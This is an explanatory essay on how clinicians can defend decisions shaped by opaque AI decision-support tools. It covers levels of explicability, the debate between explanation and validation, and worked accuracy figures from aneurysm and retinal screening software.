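# Explanatory Opacity and the Duty to Defend Clinical Decisions That Rely on AI

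## How AI enters a clinical decision and what a clinician answers for

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation for a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Conventional systems match the patient's details against a stored body of medical knowledge. Newer ones apply a model trained on data from other patients (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 2020). Such a model can produce an accurate result with no account of why it reached that result for this patient. Ursin and colleagues (2023) call the lack of such an account explanatory opacity and say it gives the clinician a duty to be prepared to challenge or defend a decision that the system influenced, especially when peers disagree. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about what would satisfy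 that duty.

### A scan that the doctor reads as normal

Suppose a woman of fifty comes to hospital with headaches. A radiologist reads her CT angiogram, a scan that uses X-rays and an injected contrast agent to show the blood vessels of the brain, and sees nothing wrong. The hospital's AI software marks a possible three-millimetre aneurysm, a bulge in a weak section of artery wall that can burst and bleed around the brain. The radiologist has to decide what to say about the bulge in the report and then sign it.

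In this example the mark appears after the radiologist has formed a view, so the radiologist can compare the two. If a hospital instead sets up the software to show the mark from the start, the radiologist never has an independent first impression. The software may also move suspicious images to the front of the queue before anyone opens them. Researchers tested that use on chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts in the LungIMPACT trial. Patients whose scans the software had moved forward did not get a lung cancer diagnosis significantly sooner, as the Clinical Services Journal reported in *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. An output can also change what happens after the reading. At Kettering General Hospital, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*, the radiology team judges whether an X-ray needs further investigation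 once the software has analysed it, and a patient may then have a CT scan on the same visit instead of days later.

The aneurysm case has a real counterpart. Researchers at Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, ran an algorithm from the company Aidoc on 3,856 brain CT angiograms from routine care and hid its alerts from the radiologists. Neuroradiologists then decided the cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed. As Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, the software flagged 101 findings absent from the radiologists' reports. The neuroradiologists confirmed 55 as aneurysms and rejected 46. The software missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists had found.

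Three measures help in reading such results. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test detects. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of the tested group who have the condition. Russo gives the sensitivities and the share of positive findings that proved correct. The remaining figures below are calculated by assuming that each aneurysm counts as one scan.

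| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found, of 195 | 165 | 140 |
| Aneurysms missed | 30 | 55 |
| False alarms | 46 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| Specificity | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Positive findings that were correct | 78.2% | 92.7% |

Both sensitivities are probably a little too high, because the specialists reviewed only disagreements, so a scan with an aneurysm that everyone missed would have been counted as healthy.

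For the woman with headaches, the relevant figure is 54%. Her radiologist has already read the scan as normal, and when the software flagged scans that radiologists had read that way, it was right 55 times in 101. The 78.2% figure covers all the software's alerts, including the many that the radiologists agreed with. Only about 1.5% of all the scans that radiologists had cleared contained an aneurysm, so an alert raises the probability from about 1.5% to 54%. This gives the radiologist a strong reason to look again, but little basis for telling the patient that she has an aneurysm.

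Prevalence matters just as much. About 5% of the Northwell scans showed an aneurysm. If a hospital ran the same software on a group in which one person in 200 had an aneurysm, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 10,000 scans would yield about 42 correct alerts and 125 false ones, so only a quarter of the alerts would be right. A clinician who defends a decision by citing the system's accuracy therefore has to know which measure the figure refers to and which patients it comes from.

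### Image readers, risk scores and language models

AI is now widely used in medical imaging, although in 2019 Sparrow and Hatherley wrote in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that AI diagnosis attracted more excitement than clinical use. In June 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists reported in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024. The most common purpose, in 58% of departments, was to help radiologists spot features of interest on scans. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Lee and Youn found that radiology also accounted for 77.5% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised between 2023 and 2025, but they caution that an authorised device has not necessarily been adopted.

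AI that reads medical images usually gives the clinician a finding to check. If it marks a bulge in an artery, for example, the radiologist can enlarge the image, measure the bulge and form an opinion about it. Risk scores are harder to check because they predict events that have not happened yet. These systems use data from the patient's electronic record to estimate, for example, the chance that someone on a ward will deteriorate. The clinician can verify the data but has no finding to examine.

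Risk scores are common in American hospitals. In the US government report *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of acute care hospitals had predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024, most often to predict how inpatients would fare. Most of these hospitals bought at least some of their models from the company that supplied the record system. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had checked at least some models locally for accuracy, but 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had done so, even though the respondent was typically the chief information officer. A ward doctor asked to defend a score may therefore have no local figures to cite.

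Language models learn from large collections of text and answer typed questions in prose. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis.

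OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, had 703,265 monthly active users in the United States by June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. This suggests that its users go well beyond background reading. The gap between these figures and the survey figures is smaller than it looks, because a doctor who asks the platform about treatment might well describe this in a survey as summarising research. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, as TechTarget notes in *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, which matters for the duty to defend because doctors often consult the system about subjects they know least well, where they are least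 able to catch a mistake.

A prose answer can also include reasons, which makes it look less opaque than a bare number. But those reasons are part of the output, so they may be medically sound without faithfully describing how the model arrived at its recommendation.

### Why a neural network is a black box

The language models and most recent image readers are neural networks, which are very long calculations arranged in layers. A scan enters as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, combines the products and passes the results on, until the last layer gives an output such as "aneurysm, 0.83".

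Training sets the network's weights. A program runs the network on thousands of labeled scans, measures how far each output is from the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Nobody writes a rule about how wide a bulge must be or which arteries are suspicious. Whatever the network has learned about aneurysms is spread across its weights, which may number in the millions.

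Engineers call the result a black box, even though the developer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, that the difficulty arises because the model combines more quantities than a human mind can follow at once. A simple risk score with eight variables does not have this problem, because a doctor can see how much the patient's age added to the total. Some of the scores that hospitals use are this simple, so AI in the broad sense is not always opaque.

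The practical danger is that a network can give good answers for the wrong reasons. Amann and colleagues describe a model at Mount Sinai hospital that separated high-risk from low-risk patients very well on X-ray images but did badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive care patients. A doctor could not have seen this from an individual result.

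### Responsibility, answerability, accountability and liability

If the radiologist dismisses the mark on the woman's scan and the aneurysm bursts six months later, people will ask whether the radiologist was responsible. They may mean quite different things by "responsible".

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Philosophers usually tie it to control over the action and to what the person knew or should have known. Answerability is narrower and means being able to give one's own reasons for what one did. Accountability adds an audience with some power over the person. Mishra adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a hospital committee or professional regulator, that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. Legal liability is a legal obligation to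 pay compensation or otherwise make good. For negligence, the injured patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care. Under strict liability, a party can owe compensation without having been at fault.

How much blame a clinician deserves does not always match whether they are called to account. Suppose a radiologist responds to an AI alert by enlarging the image, judges the bulge to be a harmless widening where a small vessel branches off, and records that judgement. If the judgement is wrong, a committee can still demand an account, but the radiologist can give one and may deserve little blame. A colleague who closes every alert unread, and happens never to miss anything, has behaved worse but will face no committee or lawsuit.

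The duty Ursin and colleagues describe is primarily one of answerability, which requires the clinician to have reasons ready even before anything has gone wrong. It becomes accountability when someone with standing asks for those reasons. The duty also covers decisions to refuse a model's advice. In one of Mishra's examples, a clinician rejects a model's diagnosis although official guidance recommends deferring to it, the patient is harmed by the resulting misdiagnosis, and a court finds negligence.

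### Giving reasons before AI

Medicine expected doctors to give reasons for their decisions long before AI. One argument for this, which Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues set out in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), is that a physician must not give a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to help. Giving a reason shows others that the physician has this knowledge. Doctors have to give reasons in several ordinary situations, and each requires a slightly different kind.

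The patient has to consent before the doctor acts. The law requires the doctor to give the patient individual information about a procedure, though not every technical detail. For magnetic resonance imaging, Amann and colleagues say the patient needs to know the core principles and especially the risks. Some facts matter to patients even when they would not change the decision. Mishra, following the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, gives the example of someone who would have an operation anyway but still wants to know that it leaves a scar.

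When one doctor takes over from another, knowing the reason for a plan helps the incoming doctor judge when to abandon it. A night doctor who is told "No blood thinners tonight, because we suspect a bleed and are waiting for the scan" can reconsider if the scan is clear, whereas the instruction alone wouldn't explain what the plan depends on. In a case conference, where specialists from several fields discuss the same patient, a stated reason lets them dispute a specific part of the argument. The surgeon may accept the radiologist's measurement but disagree with the conclusion about operating. When a second opinion differs from the first, the doctors can trace the difference to a finding that one of them overlooked or to the weight each gives to a risk.

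After a patient is harmed, reviewers try to tell an error from bad luck by establishing what the doctor knew at the time and whether the decision was reasonable given that knowledge. They depend heavily on what the doctor wrote down, because people remember a decision differently once they know the outcome.

None of these practices demanded a complete explanation. Experienced doctors rely partly on instincts that they cannot pass on to a patient, as Mishra points out, and physicians prescribed aspirin for a long time without knowing exactly how it worked. An acceptable reason was often what the doctor had observed and what usually follows from it. The radiologist in the aneurysm case can still give such a reason if a second look at the artery shows the bulge. If it shows nothing, the radiologist can give the neurosurgeon only the software's mark and whatever is known about how often such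 marks are right.

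## Four kinds of opacity and the duty attached to each

A radiologist may be unable to explain to a neurosurgeon why software marked a spot on a woman's artery, for several different reasons. The vendor may have kept the software's design secret. The design may be public but too complicated for anyone to follow. Or the radiologist may know the software well but not know why it marked that particular spot.

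*Machine Learning in Medicine* (Ferretti, Schneider and Blasimme, 2018), a study of European Union data protection law and opaque systems in healthcare, distinguishes three forms of opacity: lack of disclosure, epistemic opacity and explanatory opacity. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022) describes each. Lack of disclosure means that patients do not know who uses their scans or for what. Epistemic opacity is a lack of understanding of how the system works, either because its rules are unavailable ("procedural darkness") or because they are available but nobody can make sense of them ("procedural ignorance"). Explanatory opacity is the lack of a clinical explanation, as when a system finds a pattern that current medical knowledge cannot account for.

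Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, analysed seven statements on AI that associations of radiologists and radiographers had issued between 2018 and 2020. The associations differed in their vocabulary and reasons, but all of them cited the black-box character of the technology and took the view that a radiologist responsible for a patient must be able to explain how a decision came about. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger concluded that nobody should use an opaque system in clinical practice unless it offers "a certain degree of explicability", but left the required degree to later research.

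Ursin and Timmermann proposed the duty to defend in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (2023), written with three new co-authors. The paper keeps the three headings from 2018 but splits epistemic opacity into a failure to understand AI systems in general and a failure to understand one specific system. It pairs each of the resulting four kinds of opacity with a level of explicability that reduces it, and each level with a duty.

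| Kind of opacity | Level of explicability | Question it answers | Duty of the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of disclosure | Disclosure | Does AI play a part in this patient's care? | Not to deceive |
| Epistemic opacity, AI in general | Intelligibility | How do such systems turn inputs into outputs? | To communicate general risks |
| Epistemic opacity, one specific system | Interpretability | How does this system do it? | To identify individual and group risks |
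| Explanatory opacity | Explainability | Why did it give this output for this patient? | To be prepared to challenge or defend decisions |

The duties become more demanding further down the table. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger noted that transparency involves mostly negative duties, such as not withholding information, while explainability involves a positive duty to make the information understandable. A clinician can avoid deceiving a patient without help, but explaining one output of a neural network depends on what the developer has built in.

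Other papers use the same words differently. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a systematic review, defines explainability as the inverse of epistemic opacity, which Ursin and colleagues would call intelligibility or interpretability. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) borrows two other terms from Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, and inference opacity means they cannot say why the model predicts a given output from a given input. A hospital policy that requires "explainable AI" without defining it could therefore be read in quite different ways.

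### One scan at four levels

Suppose the radiologist looks at the woman's scan again, now thinks the mark may be right, and wants to send her for a catheter angiogram. In this test, a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries. The test carries a small risk of stroke, so the woman has to consent.

The first duty is disclosure. The radiologist had read the scan as normal, and then software flagged it. If the radiologist tells the patient "I found something on your scan", she will believe that a doctor spotted it unprompted. The sentence is not quite a lie, but it misleads her about the evidence for the test. She cannot correct the mistake by asking, because she does not know that software was involved.

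For intelligibility, the radiologist tells her what can go wrong with this kind of software, whoever makes it. It raises false alarms and misses things, and because it learned from earlier scans, it may do worse on scans unlike those. The radiologist can learn all this once and use it with every patient.

Interpretability requires knowledge of this product. The radiologist would want to know whose scans the developer used and how well the software detects bulges as small as three millimetres. If the woman has a metal clip from an earlier operation, and the developer trained the software on hardly any patients with clips, she faces an individual risk. If the software makes more mistakes on scans from an older type of machine, every patient at a hospital with such a machine shares a group risk. The 54% figure from Northwell belongs at this level, but a radiologist could have quoted it about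 any disputed finding there, including the false alarms.

Explainability concerns only her scan. The software might come with a heat map, which colours each part of the image by how much it affected the output. Suppose the colour sits on a point where a small vessel leaves the artery, and a second radiologist says the bulge is a harmless funnel-shaped widening of the kind that often occurs at such branches. The two radiologists can then enlarge the image and check whether the small vessel leaves from the tip of the bulge, as it would from a harmless widening, or from its side. If the colour had fallen on a piece of skull instead, the first radiologist would have had good reason to distrust the mark.

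The four levels overlap more in practice than in the table. In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) write that a meaningful explanation of an output in high-stakes care should give the main clinical features that drove the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the known limits of the model's reliability for patients who present in that way. Ursin and colleagues put those limits under interpretability. So a radiologist who defends the decision to order the angiogram will usually need facts about the product as well as the artery.

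### From "why this output?" to a duty to defend

Explainability answers a question about software, while the duty paired with it concerns a clinician's conduct. Getting from one to the other takes several premises, which can be put together from the 2023 scheme and the radiology statements in the earlier paper:

1. The clinician remains responsible for a diagnosis even when software contributed to it.
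2. A responsible clinician must be able to give reasons for a decision about an individual patient.
3. If a system's output changed the decision, those reasons must include why the system gave that output.
4. An explanatorily opaque system provides no account of why it gave the output.
5. So a clinician who relies on such a system needs an explanation of the output in order to be prepared to challenge or defend the decision.

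The professional bodies accept the premise about responsibility with little argument. The French radiology societies, for instance, reason that neither machines nor algorithms are autonomous moral or legal entities, so the physician is responsible for the diagnosis even if the decision-making is automated. The demand for reasons is equally traditional. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (2022) describes it as an expectation that clinicians can trace the steps of their diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. Allowing them to reconstruct the steps later leaves room for experienced doctors to use their instincts.

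The argument's weak point is its claim that reasons for the decision must include reasons for the output. This is plausible when the clinician has no other evidence, as with a risk score for an event that has not happened yet. It is much less plausible for the aneurysm. If the radiologist looks where the software pointed and sees a bulge, the bulge justifies the angiogram, just as it would if a medical student had pointed at the screen. The output changed the decision by directing the radiologist's attention, but the defence of the decision does not depend on it. The argument therefore establishes a need for explanation only where the clinician cannot check the output independently. Some philosophers deny that explanation is needed even there, because they think proof of a system's reliability is a sufficient defence.

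Peer disagreement, which Ursin and colleagues single out, shows why general knowledge of the system may not be enough to defend a decision. It is not one of the premises, since a clinician must be prepared even if nobody disagrees. Two equally competent radiologists may disagree about a mark the software has placed on a scan, when both know that the software is right in about half of such cases. Citing that figure won't settle the disagreement, because each has already taken it into account. Something about this artery, or about what the software responded to in this image, could change one radiologist's mind. The radiologist who wants to dismiss the mark can also face a "challenge" and owes the other one reasons just as much.

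Because the wording is "be prepared", the duty requires a clinician to explain an individual output when someone asks for an explanation or disputes the decision, but not as a routine part of every consent. Disclosure cannot wait for a request, as the case of the woman with headaches illustrates. The developers' task is no easier when explanation can wait, because a clinician whose software cannot account for its outputs is unprepared even if no patient ever asks.

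The French radiology societies went further, holding that a physician who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use the algorithm, even as a second opinion. Taken literally, this rule would exclude software like the system at Northwell, despite the aneurysms it caught. The rule is reasonable only if "explain" can mean showing the patient the aneurysm. A duty of readiness that clinicians can meet by checking the result independently would not exclude such software.

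### A causal explanation, or a report of what mattered

Ursin and colleagues define explanatory opacity as the absence of a causal explanation. But several of the technical remedies they list, such as heat maps and rankings of a patient's test results by their influence on a risk score, show only what the model's output depends on. Whether this counts as a causal explanation depends on what one wants to explain.

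*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) discusses a well-known model that predicts death from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the training data because the hospital had sent those patients to intensive care and treated them aggressively. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, it would lead them to send home patients with asthma, who needed that treatment.

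If the model came with a tool that reported what each score depended on, an admitting doctor might read that "asthma lowered this patient's score". The report would be correct. It would also explain the score causally, in a sense, because the score would have been higher without the asthma. But it would not explain the patient's risk of dying, since asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. The treatment that earlier patients had received caused the pattern, and the report would not mention that treatment.

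Such a report can still help a doctor challenge a score, even though it explains nothing about the disease. Anyone who knows about lungs would find the line about asthma suspicious and refuse to rely on the score. Defending a score is harder. If the tool had listed old age and low blood pressure, the doctor could sound convincing by repeating these to a colleague, because both do make pneumonia more dangerous. But the list would not show that the model had given them the right weight for this patient, or that the rest of the calculation was sound. Ibrahim and Hudson add that two common tools, SHAP and LIME, build simplified approximations of a model, so the list may not even describe the model accurately.

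Ursin and colleagues could reply that they want the cause of the output, not the cause of the disease, in which case their remedies fit their definition fairly well. But the neurosurgeon who asks why the woman needs an angiogram is asking about her artery, and "the software responded to this junction" describes only the software. To defend the angiogram, the radiologist must also judge that the junction is the right thing to respond to and that its shape suggests an aneurysm. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue for much the same division of labour in *Critical Engagement*. They say designers should let medical practitioners understand how models reach their recommendations, so that practitioners can engage with them critically.

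On this reading, the 2018 and 2023 papers also use "explanatory opacity" differently. On Goisauf and Cano Abadía's account, Ferretti and colleagues used it in 2018 for patterns that medicine cannot explain. Ursin and colleagues used it in 2023 for a missing answer to "why this output?". Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. A risk score might add up eight variables, one of which predicts death for reasons that no physiologist understands. That score is opaque in the 2018 sense but not in the 2023 sense, because a doctor can see exactly how the total came about. The reverse is true of a neural network that marks a large and obvious aneurysm. Medicine can explain why such a bulge is dangerous, but nobody can say how the network arrived at its output.

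The remedies differ. Physiologists would have to do research to explain the variable, and no tool attached to the software could replace that research. Explaining the network requires better methods for analysing models. The duty to defend makes sense only in the 2023 meaning. If defending a decision required a full clinical explanation of the pattern behind it, clinicians could not have defended prescribing aspirin before anyone knew how it worked.

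### Whether explicability is a separate principle

Ethicists also disagree about where a duty like this gets its authority. Much of medical ethics rests on four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared several sets of principles for AI and found that these four covered most of their content. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). They said it enables the other four. For example, a doctor who has no idea how a system works cannot tell whether it is doing good or harm.

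The European Commission's expert group on AI adopted the proposal, and Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) applied the five principles to clinical care in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*. Loi and colleagues, whom Adams cites, thought one addition was too few and wanted three: control, transparency and accountability.

Ursin, Timmermann and Steger argue that explicability is unnecessary as a fifth principle because the existing four already cover its purposes. Doctors need to understand a result so that they can catch errors, which beneficence and non-maleficence already require. Patients need to understand how a doctor assessed them in order to give informed consent, which falls under respect for autonomy. Patients who are refused treatment may demand to know why, which is a matter of justice. They also object that Beauchamp and Childress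 meant their principles to express a morality that everyone shares, and a principle made for one technology is harder to present as part of such a morality. The lists of principles were already growing, with seven in public health, ten in global health nursing and sixteen in a proposal for AI in nuclear medicine. They do concede that the word "explicability" is useful, because it reminds doctors that communicating with a patient takes more effort than disclosing facts.

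Cortese and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022 with a shorter argument. They argued that a moral principle is a general norm about final ends. If explicability matters only because it serves the other principles, it depends on them and is not itself a principle.

Adams rejects that idea of a principle. On an older understanding of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, principles sit between moral theories and practical decisions. People who hold rival theories can accept the same principles and use them to guide decisions while still disagreeing about foundations. Adams argues that explicability fits this description because, on every plausible moral theory, professionals must understand what they work with if they are to answer for harm. Adams also holds that explicability can be a principle even if its role is to support the others. The philosopher Joseph DeMarco had already proposed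 a "mutuality principle", which requires people to act so that the other principles do not come into conflict. Because it is about the other four, it cannot follow from them, and Adams says the same of explicability.

This succeeds against Cortese and colleagues, whose argument depends on a definition that Adams shows to be optional. It is weaker against Ursin, Timmermann and Steger, who can accept the middle level and still ask what the fifth principle requires that the others do not. Adams's best answer is that using a tool one knows one cannot understand would be reckless, whatever the outcome. But recklessness normally means exposing people to risk without good reason, which non-maleficence already covers. The answer is also vague about how much a clinician must understand. It makes a fair case for intelligibility and interpretability, since a doctor who knows nothing of a system's limits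 is taking chances with patients, but it does not show that the doctor must be able to explain every output.

Adams anticipates a further objection, that doctors are black boxes too. If opaque decisions are unacceptable in medicine, the intuitive judgements of good clinicians seem unacceptable as well. Adams replies, drawing on the philosopher Uwe Peters, that doctors absorb the norms of their profession during training. Others can study those norms to find the reasons behind a decision, even if the doctor cannot state them. A model has no comparable link to socially tested standards.

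The pneumonia model is an awkward case for this reply. People explained its strange result for asthma by examining the social setting of the data, where a hospital routinely sent certain patients to intensive care. So one can sometimes explain a model by its surroundings, as Adams explains a doctor. A firmer contrast is that a doctor can respond to questions. Beil and colleagues grant that human thinking is opaque, but observe that one can ask people to justify a conclusion that is in doubt. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) likewise gives, as one difference between a colleague's opacity and a model's, that a colleague can be questioned and held accountable. A radiologist who recognised an aneurysm at a glance can look again, answer the neurosurgeon's objection and withdraw the report. Language models also answer follow-up questions, so for them the contrast rests more on accountability,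 since no professional regulator can summon a model.

The wider debate over whether clinical AI must be explainable remains open. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against the requirement and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

The duty to defend requires different things depending on which principle supports it in a given case. If the aim is to prevent harm, whatever catches the most errors will satisfy the duty, and that might be careful testing of the software with no explanation of individual outputs. If the aim is to respect the woman with headaches as someone who decides about her own body, she is owed reasons she can follow, even if they do not make the diagnosis more accurate.

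## Whether a defence needs an explanation or only proof of reliability

Suppose a second look at the woman's artery is inconclusive because the bulge is too small for anyone to tell an aneurysm from a harmless widening. A neurosurgeon asks why the woman should have an angiogram, and the radiologist has only the software's mark as evidence. The radiologist could try to explain why the software marked that spot, or could say that the software has passed proper tests and give its record on such marks.

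Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the positions behind these two answers. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if she has a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards and which lets her understand why the system gave that output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

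On the Explanation View, a defence requires an explanation, while on the Validation View proof of reliability is enough, so the two conflict over systems that have passed their tests but offer no explanation. One could reject both views by holding that a clinician needs more than test results, but not necessarily an explanation of the individual output.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known argument for validation in 2019. Doctors had by then prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it works. They accept it because studies show that it helps. London thinks medicine should treat diagnostic models the same way. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarises his proposal that researchers should test a model as they test other interventions, preferably in randomised trials, and look at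 how patients fare as well as how often the model is right.

London also thinks explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Blackman and Veerapen quote this case and a similar one, in which doctors gave patients drugs after heart attacks to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, but the drugs increased deaths from those rhythms. In both cases a plausible account of the mechanism made doctors confident in a harmful practice, and a plausible account of an AI output could do the same.

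London even defends the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because its predictions were correct given the aggressive treatment these patients normally receive. Doctors thought the model was wrong because they took its predictions to assume the same treatment for everyone. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, accept this reading but point out that the model's accuracy was no use to doctors until someone told them what level of care its predictions assumed.

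Grote's main objection to the comparison with drugs is that trial results for software generalise poorly to new settings. If a drug trial includes patients from all the relevant groups, doctors can often expect a similar effect in ordinary practice. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients are different. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable. Grote also describes models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of these models relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

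Blackman and Veerapen reply that these are faults in a model or its training data, which people can find by examining how the developer built and tested it. Explaining an output does not make a model work elsewhere. This seems right about Thailand, where a trial run in the clinic would have exposed the problem. The Covid-19 models are a harder case for their view, because a test on more X-rays from the same sources would have shown excellent results and missed the fault, and heat maps can help to reveal this kind of fault. But auditors can use heat maps before any patient is involved. London can accept explanations as a tool for auditors and still deny that the clinician needs one for each output.

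Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who sees another difference between lithium and a black box. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient went into the decision, but doesn't know which facts a black box used. The doctor can therefore hold back on lithium if people of the patient's age or ethnicity were rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor using a black box can still compare the patient with the people in the training data, which is true if the developer has published who those people were.

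### What makes a system reliable

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed the case for validation in 2021 by asking what evidence entitles a doctor to believe an opaque system. Their position, computational reliabilism, is a version of the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. They doubt that transparency gives the doctor better grounds for belief, because a method that explains an opaque system is often opaque itself, and the doctor then needs evidence for believing the method.

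Grote lists their four indicators of reliability, which can be applied to the aneurysm software. Verification and validation would establish that the program does what its designers intended and that its marks match the aneurysms test patients actually have. Robustness analysis would show whether the results hold up when the images are noisier or come from a different scanner. The history of implementations would cover the hospitals where the software failed as well as those where it worked. The last indicator is expert knowledge, which radiologists could supply by judging whether the software's marks make anatomical sense.

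Grote thinks these are the right things to ask about but too vague to use, since nobody has worked out which tests and thresholds they imply for medical models. Durán and Jongsma formally define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. By that standard, a hospital whose old software found half of all aneurysms could call a replacement reliable if it found slightly more than half.

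Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that a system can be more reliable than doctors across a whole population but less reliable in the local community, or among patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. Sometimes there is a reason, as with the woman's scan, where the 54% from Northwell is a better guide than the 78% for all alerts because it reflects more of what the radiologist knows about her case. A figure for a still narrower group, such as women of fifty with three-millimetre bulges that a radiologist had dismissed, would be better again if it were dependable, but the group would probably contain too few patients.

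### What "90% accurate" defends in a single case

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 2% of them have. Its system detects the disease in 90% of the patients who have it and clears 90% of those who don't.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 900 patients out of 1,000, so a doctor can truthfully call it 90% accurate. But only 18 of the 116 patients it flags have the disease, or about 16%. The system is nine times as likely to flag an ill patient as a healthy one, but healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 49 to 1, so the odds that a flagged patient is ill are 9 to 49.

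The alarm raises a patient's probability of disease from 2% to 16%, so a doctor can defend looking again or ordering a safe second test. It does not justify telling the patient that she probably has the disease, because more than five in six flagged patients don't, and it justifies a dangerous treatment even less. A doctor has much stronger grounds for reassuring a patient whom the system clears, since only 2 of those 884 patients are ill.

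Overall accuracy is a poor guide to reliability. In a group where 2% of people have the disease, a program that cleared everyone without looking at any images would be 98% accurate but would find no disease.

How likely the disease is after an alarm also depends on what the doctor already knows about the patient. If the patient's symptoms made the disease 20% likely beforehand, the same alarm would raise the probability to about 69%, provided the system works equally well in patients with such symptoms. A doctor who defends a decision only by saying that the system is 90% accurate has not accounted for how likely this patient was to have the disease before the alarm.

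These figures are close to those of a real product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reviewing them. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports that in the main trial its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, and that the researchers had deliberately recruited extra people likely to have the disease. At a clinic where 2% of patients had it, only about 16% of positive results would be correct if the system performed as it did in the trial.

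The 16% is an average over everyone the system flagged, and the doctor would like to know whether this patient is one of the 18 who are ill or one of the 98 who are healthy. An explanation can help only if it tends to look different in the two groups. Suppose the system draws a heat map for each alarm, and the map highlights a plausible abnormality in all 18 ill patients and in half of the 98 healthy ones. Of the 67 patients with plausible heat maps, 18 are ill, so a plausible map raises the probability of illness to 27%. If heat maps looked plausible equally often in both groups, the probability would stay at 16% however convincing they were. So an explanation also needs to be validated before a doctor can use it to defend a diagnosis.

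### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of validation often say that their opponents expect more of software than of doctors. Zerilli and colleagues observed in 2019 that people are frequently mistaken about how they reached a decision and invent reasons afterwards. A radiologist who points to a tumour's irregular edge, for example, may have recognised the cancer before noticing the edge. Blackman and Veerapen add that about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and that doctors follow them anyway. They prefer comparing AI with guidelines to the popular comparison with MRI scanners, because the radiologists who interpret MRI scans understand the physics.

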